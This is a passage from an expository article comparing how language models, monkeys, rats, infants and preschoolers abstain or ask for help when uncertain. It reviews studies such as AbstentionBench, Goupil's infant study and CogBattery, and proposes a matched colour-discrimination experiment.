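Models also commonly fail in the opposite way, by answering when they should abstain. Most reasoning training, like most benchmarks, scores an abstention no higher than a wrong answer, which encourages guessing. Kirichenko and colleagues measured abstention with AbstentionBench, their 2025 collection of 20 datasets with questions that have no known answer, rest on a false premise, leave out necessary information or have other problems. In two pairs of models, abstention fell by an average of 24% after reasoning training.

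AbstentionBench mostly tests whether a model can identify defective questions, not questions it lacks the knowledge to answer. Ling and colleagues see no conflict between its findings and their own. They think training can make a model too ready both to answer unanswerable questions and to decline answerable ones, because the training signal doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of question.

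Results for newer models are mixed. In tests by Mohamadi and colleagues, 11 frontier models typically abstained on less than 1% of questions, even with large penalties in the prompt. But Kalai and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini abstained far more often than the older o4-mini when the scoring wasn't stated. The 8-billion-parameter model that Pan and colleagues trained had a higher F1 score than three proprietary models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, on the AbstentionBench questions with no known answer. None of these comparisons isolates the effect of reasoning training in a current model, so they can't show whether the 24% drop persists.

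### Telling the causes apart

High accuracy on forced trials does not identify the cause, because either cause can lead a model to abstain on questions it can answer correctly. An experimenter can learn more by changing the prompt while keeping the option to abstain.

| Check | If the prompt is the cause | If training is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Reword the instructions and the option | Abstention changes markedly | The model keeps declining |
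| Look at questions it always gets right when forced | It answers most of them | It declines them too |
| Inspect the training log, if available | No sign of collapse | Average reward rises towards 0 while coverage falls |

If the prompt is the problem, the experimenter can state that every question has an answer, if that is true, and offer "I don't know" without suggesting that the question may be undetermined. This fix follows from the confusion in the logic experiments, but it still needs a direct test. Ling and colleagues recommend longer reasoning, but none of their ten experimental settings tests it.

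For training, there is better evidence for keeping the penalty below *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the accuracy of the model being trained. At 85% accuracy, the limit is about 5.7. No GSM8K run below its limit collapsed. A developer who needs a higher penalty could start with a low one and raise it as accuracy improves. Bottman and Oblomkov tested a similar schedule on logic problems, where the risk was that a model would claim a conclusion it could not prove. Models trained first on a reward given only for valid proofs remained at least 67% honest under a harsher reward, while models trained on the harsher reward from the start fell to between 4% and 15% before partly recovering. They did not test the schedule on abstention.

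Training on reported confidence, as Che and colleagues propose, has the most direct evidence, because it kept models answering on the same mixture of questions that had led them to stop. It suits a developer who wants reliable abstentions and can apply the confidence threshold outside the model. An experimenter who wants to know whether the model itself chooses well would still have to let it choose between answering and abstaining.

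## Comparing models with animals and children

Hampton's monkeys learned through practice that they could skip a memory test, while GPT-4o's prompt described option 5. Young children fall somewhere in between. They can follow a short instruction but are poor at saying how sure they are, so psychologists have given them the same kinds of tests they give animals.

### Asking for help at 20 months

Goupil, Romand-Monnier and Kouider (2016), in *Infants ask for help when they know they don’t know*, tested 80 infants aged about 20 months. Each infant watched an experimenter hide a toy under one of two boxes, waited 3 to 12 seconds, then pointed to a box and got the toy if the choice was correct. On some trials a curtain blocked the view of the hiding, so the infant could only guess. Half of the infants had learned in two practice trials that if they looked at their parent, the parent would push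 the correct box forward. The other half had no such help.

Infants who could ask for help pointed correctly 66% of the time, compared with 56% for those who could not. The infants who could ask made errors on a smaller share of all trials and answered correctly on just as large a share. The 21 infants included in the analysis of difficulty asked more often after longer delays and when the curtain had blocked their view.

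Goupil and colleagues reject several simpler explanations. They argue that if the chance to involve a parent had only made the infants more eager, the infants would have answered correctly more often. The infants also had little opportunity to learn which trials go badly, since each had at most two at any level of difficulty, and they did not ask for help more often as the session went on. Infants in the other group sometimes turned to their parents too, but no more often on hard trials, which counts against the idea that turning to a parent was a default when no memory came to mind.

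The argument about keenness doesn't account for lucky guesses. With two boxes, an infant who has forgotten which is correct still points to it half the time, so asking instead of guessing should remove as many correct answers as errors. The infants asked about 1.4 times each in roughly eight trials. Replacing that many guesses would have raised accuracy from 56% to only about 57%. The actual gain is too large to explain this way, as it was for Foote and Crystal's rats, unless something often drew the infants to the wrong box. Some of the gain may be chance, or the infants who could ask may have paid more attention, which offset the loss of lucky guesses.

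The rise in asking on hard trials does not have this problem, but it is the weaker of the two signatures used with animals. The infants could have responded to the length of the delay, and practice had taught them to ask on the trials where they could not see the hiding. The result also leaves out many infants. Fourteen of the 40 who could ask never did, and Goupil and colleagues excluded another 51 from the study, 21 because they did not point during practice.

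### Skipping questions at three and a half

*Three-year-old children can access their own memory to guide responses* (Balcomb and Gerken, 2008) adapted a monkey memory test for children aged about three and a half. The children watched a film that paired invented animals with familiar objects, such as a fire truck. They then saw each of 11 animals again and touched either the animal, to answer a two-choice question about its object, or an arrow, to skip the question. They heard a cheer after a correct answer and an "uh-oh" after a wrong one. Afterwards, as forced trials, they answered all 11 questions, including the ones they had skipped.

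| Experiment | Children | Saw the two objects before deciding | Correct on accepted questions | Correct on skipped questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | Yes | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | 29 | No | 78% | 56% |

The percentages cover only the 16 children in each experiment who accepted some questions and skipped others. By a rough calculation from the published averages, these children's skip rate was 22 or 23 percentage points higher on questions they would get wrong than on questions they would get right. The same gap was about 10 points for GPT-4o and 46 for the models that Ling and colleagues tested on logic problems. The children's figure overstates the gap for the whole group, because it excludes the 19 of the 54 children who accepted every question and the three who skipped every question.

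The children answered the skipped questions later, so they might have forgotten some of the pairs. To check this, Balcomb and Gerken had 27 other children answer every question straight after the film. These children got 64% right, no better than the 70% that children in the second experiment averaged across accepted and skipped questions. Children who could skip got 78% of their accepted questions right, and their higher accuracy than the children who had to answer every question is the stronger signature.

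The children needed two short practice sessions, whereas monkeys had needed thousands of trials on a similar test. The monkeys succeeded only when they could see the possible answers while deciding, but the children also succeeded without seeing them.

A child might accept a question because they like the animal, or because searching their memory turns up something above a fixed strength. Balcomb and Gerken mention both possibilities, but suggest that memory monitoring may consist of such signals. The same problem arose with Jozefowiez and colleagues' simulated rat.

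Balcomb and Gerken also report that children who accepted about as many questions as they got right had better memories. This is weaker evidence of a link between memory and monitoring than it seems, because many children accepted nearly every question. A child who does this and has a good memory will also get most questions right, so the two counts will be close even without monitoring.

### Sorting presents at four and a half

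Beran, Decker and colleagues (2012), in *Uncertainty Monitoring by Young Children in a Computerized Task*, tested perception instead of memory. They recruited 22 children with an average age of four and a half, and analysed the results of 17. On each trial a present appeared in one of 20 shades from pure blue to pure pink. The child was supposed to give blue presents to a boy mouse and pink ones to a girl mouse, but could instead give the present to a helper, who passed it to the right mouse. A happy or sad face appeared whenever the child chose a mouse without the helper. Every fifth present earned a sticker, whether or not the child had sorted it correctly.

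Most children sorted more than 70 presents, and they asked for help most often with shades near the middle. Across the 20 shades, requests for help correlated with accuracy at −0.49. Beran and colleagues do not say whether they counted requests for help as incorrect trials. If they did, the scoring itself produced part of the correlation.

The experiment included no forced trials, so it couldn't test for the stronger signature. The children saw the result of each choice and could have learned which shades led to sad faces. They could also have treated purplish as a third colour that belonged to the helper, since the instructions told them to use the helper if they didn't know whether a present was pink or blue.

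In Beran and colleagues' task, the helper was always right and asking carried no penalty, so a child who only wanted each mouse to get the right present should always have asked. Beran and colleagues still consider the children less efficient than adults or monkeys because they asked for help across the middle third of the range. Goupil's infants could also have got the toy every time by asking. Two infants did ask every time, and the analysis excluded them because they never pointed. These tasks can show that asking rises with difficulty, but not whether a child asks too much or too little.

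### Acting on uncertainty before describing it

Children seem to act on their uncertainty before they can report it reliably. The Association for Psychological Science's *Preschoolers Can Reflect on What They Don't Know* describes a study of 81 preschoolers in which four- and five-year-olds gave lower confidence ratings to their wrong answers than to their right ones, but three-year-olds did not. The wording of the question may matter, since *Three‐year‐old Children Make Explicit Metacognitive Judgments* reports that three-year-olds can make such judgments if asked appropriately.

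Younger infants also show evidence of monitoring without words. *Behavioral and Neural Indices of Metacognitive Sensitivity in Preverbal Infants* reports that infants, including 12-month-olds, can judge their own decisions after making them. In *I don't know but I know who to ask*, Bazhydai, Westermann and Parise found that 12-month-olds turned to the better-informed of the available adults, and only when they needed information. The Delegate Game gives models a similar choice.

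Language models' descriptions of their uncertainty may be less informative than their internal signals. *CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 54 open models with published human data on 13 psychological tasks. On two-choice knowledge questions, people's confidence ratings separated right answers from wrong ones with a score of 0.714, where 0.5 is chance, while the models' ratings averaged 0.573. The models' token probabilities did about as well as people's ratings. An experimenter who relied only on ratings would underestimate the models, much as verbal tests can underestimate three-year-olds.

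### An animal test for artificial agents

Voudouris, Voudouris and Cheke (2025), in *Using Tools From Animal Psychology to Measure Metacognition in Artificial Intelligence*, applied the animal procedure directly to deep reinforcement learning agents and to vision-language models, which take images as well as text. Both had to learn to tell apart two stimuli that varied in similarity. They received a reward for a correct choice and a punishment for a wrong one, and they could also decline to choose. The study measured how often they declined and how this changed with the similarity of the stimuli.

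The published abstract reports "some limited evidence" that the systems monitored their uncertainty, but it doesn't mention abstention rates, reward sizes, model names or forced trials. If the systems declined more often as the stimuli became more alike, that would be only the weaker sign of uncertainty monitoring.

The reinforcement learning agents learn their choices from rewards, so if one of them declines hard trials, the associative objection applies to it in full. That agent could then serve as a baseline for other subjects, like the simulated animals of Smith's group and of Jozefowiez and colleagues, with the advantage that it can take the same test from the same images.

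### How the subjects differ

| | Animals | Children | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| How they learn the payoffs | Hundreds or thousands of trials | Brief practice and instructions | Usually a sentence in the prompt |
| What they earn | Food or drink | A toy, stickers or cheerful sounds | Points, usually only described |
| Fatigue and waiting | Both can affect choices | Both can affect choices | No fatigue, and waiting is only described |
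| Memory of earlier trials | Partial | Partial | Full text in one conversation, nothing in a new one |
| Human writing about uncertainty | None | Little or none | Vast amounts |

Long training makes a positive result in animals harder to interpret, because it can teach them which stimuli to avoid. Telling a model the payoffs avoids this problem but makes a negative result harder to interpret, because the model may register its uncertainty and fail to work out which action the payoffs favor. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (You, Jia and colleagues, 2026) separated these steps in seven open models. All seven picked the larger of two numbers at least 98.5% of the time, but when given the accuracies and score deductions, they chose the better action on only 58.5% to 69.0% of trials. Supplying the expected score of each action raised this to between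 83.4% and 99.7%. Fine-tuning three of the models on the task cut the average loss from poor choices by 59% to 87%, so a model that fails with stated payoffs may do much better after training, as animals do.

A hungry rat has a reason to want food pellets, but a model may have a usable signal of confidence and still give no weight to points, so a negative result is ambiguous. One CogBattery task is based on an experiment in which people judged whether strings of letters followed a hidden grammar and wagered sweets on their answers. The models had no real sweets to wager, and 37 of the 54 always chose the same wager, including some that classified the strings accurately. They may have had no usable signal of confidence, or they may have given the stakes no weight. Food can cast doubt on a positive result instead, because it can make opting out attractive in itself.

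A drowsy monkey may make more errors and also opt out more, so the two can rise together without any monitoring of uncertainty. This makes positive results in animals and children harder to interpret. Fatigue is not a concern for models, but they can react to the mention of a wait. When You and colleagues told seven models that an expert would reply after 0 seconds, five asked for help more often, by up to 23 percentage points, even though the statement described no delay and deducted no points. A model's response to a described wait can therefore produce a false positive or hide a real effect of confidence.

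Memory tests for monkeys use a delay to make them forget, but text in a model's context stays available. In a digit-span task where Hou and colleagues left the material visible, models repeated lists of nine digits correctly 75% of the time, compared with 33% for people. A model that never skips such a test may have nothing to be unsure about, so its failure to skip is weak evidence that it can't recognize uncertainty. A positive result is also doubtful if the model can see how it did on earlier questions. Starting a new conversation for each question removes that information, but it also removes the practice that animals had.

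A model may be imitating written accounts of uncertainty, which infants and monkeys can't do, so its positive results are harder to interpret than theirs. The training data may also include descriptions of the animal experiments, so a familiar design could prompt a model to reproduce the expected pattern.

### What comparative methods can offer

Animal psychologists have been judging unfamiliar minds for over a century. *Bringing comparative cognition approaches to AI systems*, by Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz, recommends the psychologists' methods because they guard against both underestimating and overestimating a subject. Dogs once seemed unable to keep track of a hidden reward, but the moving container in the test had distracted them, and later tests suggested that they could. Similarly, language models struggle with sums of large numbers partly because of how they split digits into tokens,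 and splitting them differently improves the results considerably.

The standard warning about overestimating ability is Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic in the early 1900s but was responding to his owner's unconscious cues. Voudouris and colleagues compare him to image classifiers that match human accuracy on ordinary photographs by relying on textures and patterns, but fail when the images are changed in ways people can't see. An accuracy score alone would not reveal that reliance. Forced trials, transfer to new tasks and trials with nothing to know each rule out a particular simpler explanation of a good score.

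The comparison is misleading when someone infers a similar mechanism from a similar curve. Smith, Couchman and Beran (2012), in *The highs and lows of theoretical interpretation in animal-metacognition research*, describe an emerging consensus that animals share "functional parallels" with human metacognition. "Functional parallels" means a similar role in behaviour, which is a weaker claim than a similar process.

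In CogBattery's version of the n-back task, a subject must say whether the current letter matches the one two steps earlier. Both people and models report more false matches on lures, which are letters that appeared recently but in the wrong position. But the models also reported matches for 33% of ordinary non-matching letters, compared with 7% for people. Hou and colleagues conclude that the shared lure effect does not establish a shared mechanism.

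The help-seeking experiment by You and colleagues is closer to abstention. All seven models asked for help more often when they were less confident, which is the pattern psychologists look for in children. But when the penalty for waiting was highest, a model that asked for help scored at most −0.5 points, while one that answered alone scored at least 0. The models still asked for help on 21% to 94% of questions. Something other than the value of help was therefore driving many of their requests, even though the overall pattern looked sensible.

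No animal or child took exactly this test, so neither a match nor a mismatch between their results and a model's proves much. Giving all three equivalent tests would make either result easier to interpret.

### A matched experiment

A matched test needs questions that a four-year-old can answer, so questions about the Rosenblatt Award won't work. An experimenter could show two coloured squares to adults, children aged four and five, and vision-language models, and ask which square is bluer. The overall shade should vary at random, so that no single colour signals a hard trial, as purple may have done for the children in Beran's study. The experimenter should tell subjects that one square is always bluer, because otherwise they may skip a pair that they think is identical.

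A correct answer earns 5 stars and a wrong one earns 0. Skipping earns 3 stars in one session and 4 in another, so answering and skipping have equal expected value when the chance of being correct is 60% and 80%, respectively. Children exchange their stars for stickers and adults exchange theirs for money, while the models are only shown the total. This difference can't be removed, so the sessions need to test whether each subject tries to earn stars at all.

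Beran's children completed up to 79 trials in a sitting, so 60 is a reasonable length for a session.

| Trials | Number | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Forced | 24 | Estimate accuracy at each level of similarity |
| Free, with the same 24 pairs | 24 | See which pairs the subject skips |
| Free, with both squares covered | 6 | Nothing to know, so skipping is best |
| Free, with skipping worth 1 star | 6 | Answering is always best |

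The experimenter mixes the forced and free trials at random, leaves each pair in view until the subject responds, and sets no time limit. The squares swap sides between a pair's forced and free trials so that a preference for one side isn't mistaken for knowledge. After a short practice with visible results, all subjects see only the total at the end of the session. The models receive the same practice and instructions in one continuous conversation. A second run with a new conversation for each trial, starting from the same practice, would show whether earlier trials in the conversation affect the models' choices.

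Every pair may be easy for some models, and most may be hard for some children. The pairs should therefore vary enough in difficulty for each group's forced accuracy to run from near 50% to near 100%, and the comparison should match the groups' trials by accuracy. One session with 60 children who answer about 60% of the free trials would estimate the difference between free and forced accuracy to within roughly 4 percentage points, or somewhat less precisely once differences between children are included. Sixty runs of one model could not replace 60 subjects, because they describe only that model.

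The same exclusion rule also has to apply to every group. Goupil and colleagues excluded infants who never pointed, and Kumaran and colleagues excluded Llama 3.1 70B because it rarely abstained. Dropping such subjects makes a group look more selective than it is, so the main result should include all subjects that pass the practice, even those that never abstain.

At any given level of similarity, a subject that monitors its own perception should be more accurate on free trials than on forced ones. It should also skip more when skipping is worth 4 stars than when it is worth 3. Because all three groups see the same pairs, the experimenter can also compare the pairs a model skips with the pairs it gets wrong and the pairs adults get wrong. If the skips match the adults' errors better than the model's own, the model is responding to what people find hard instead of to its own chance of being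 right.
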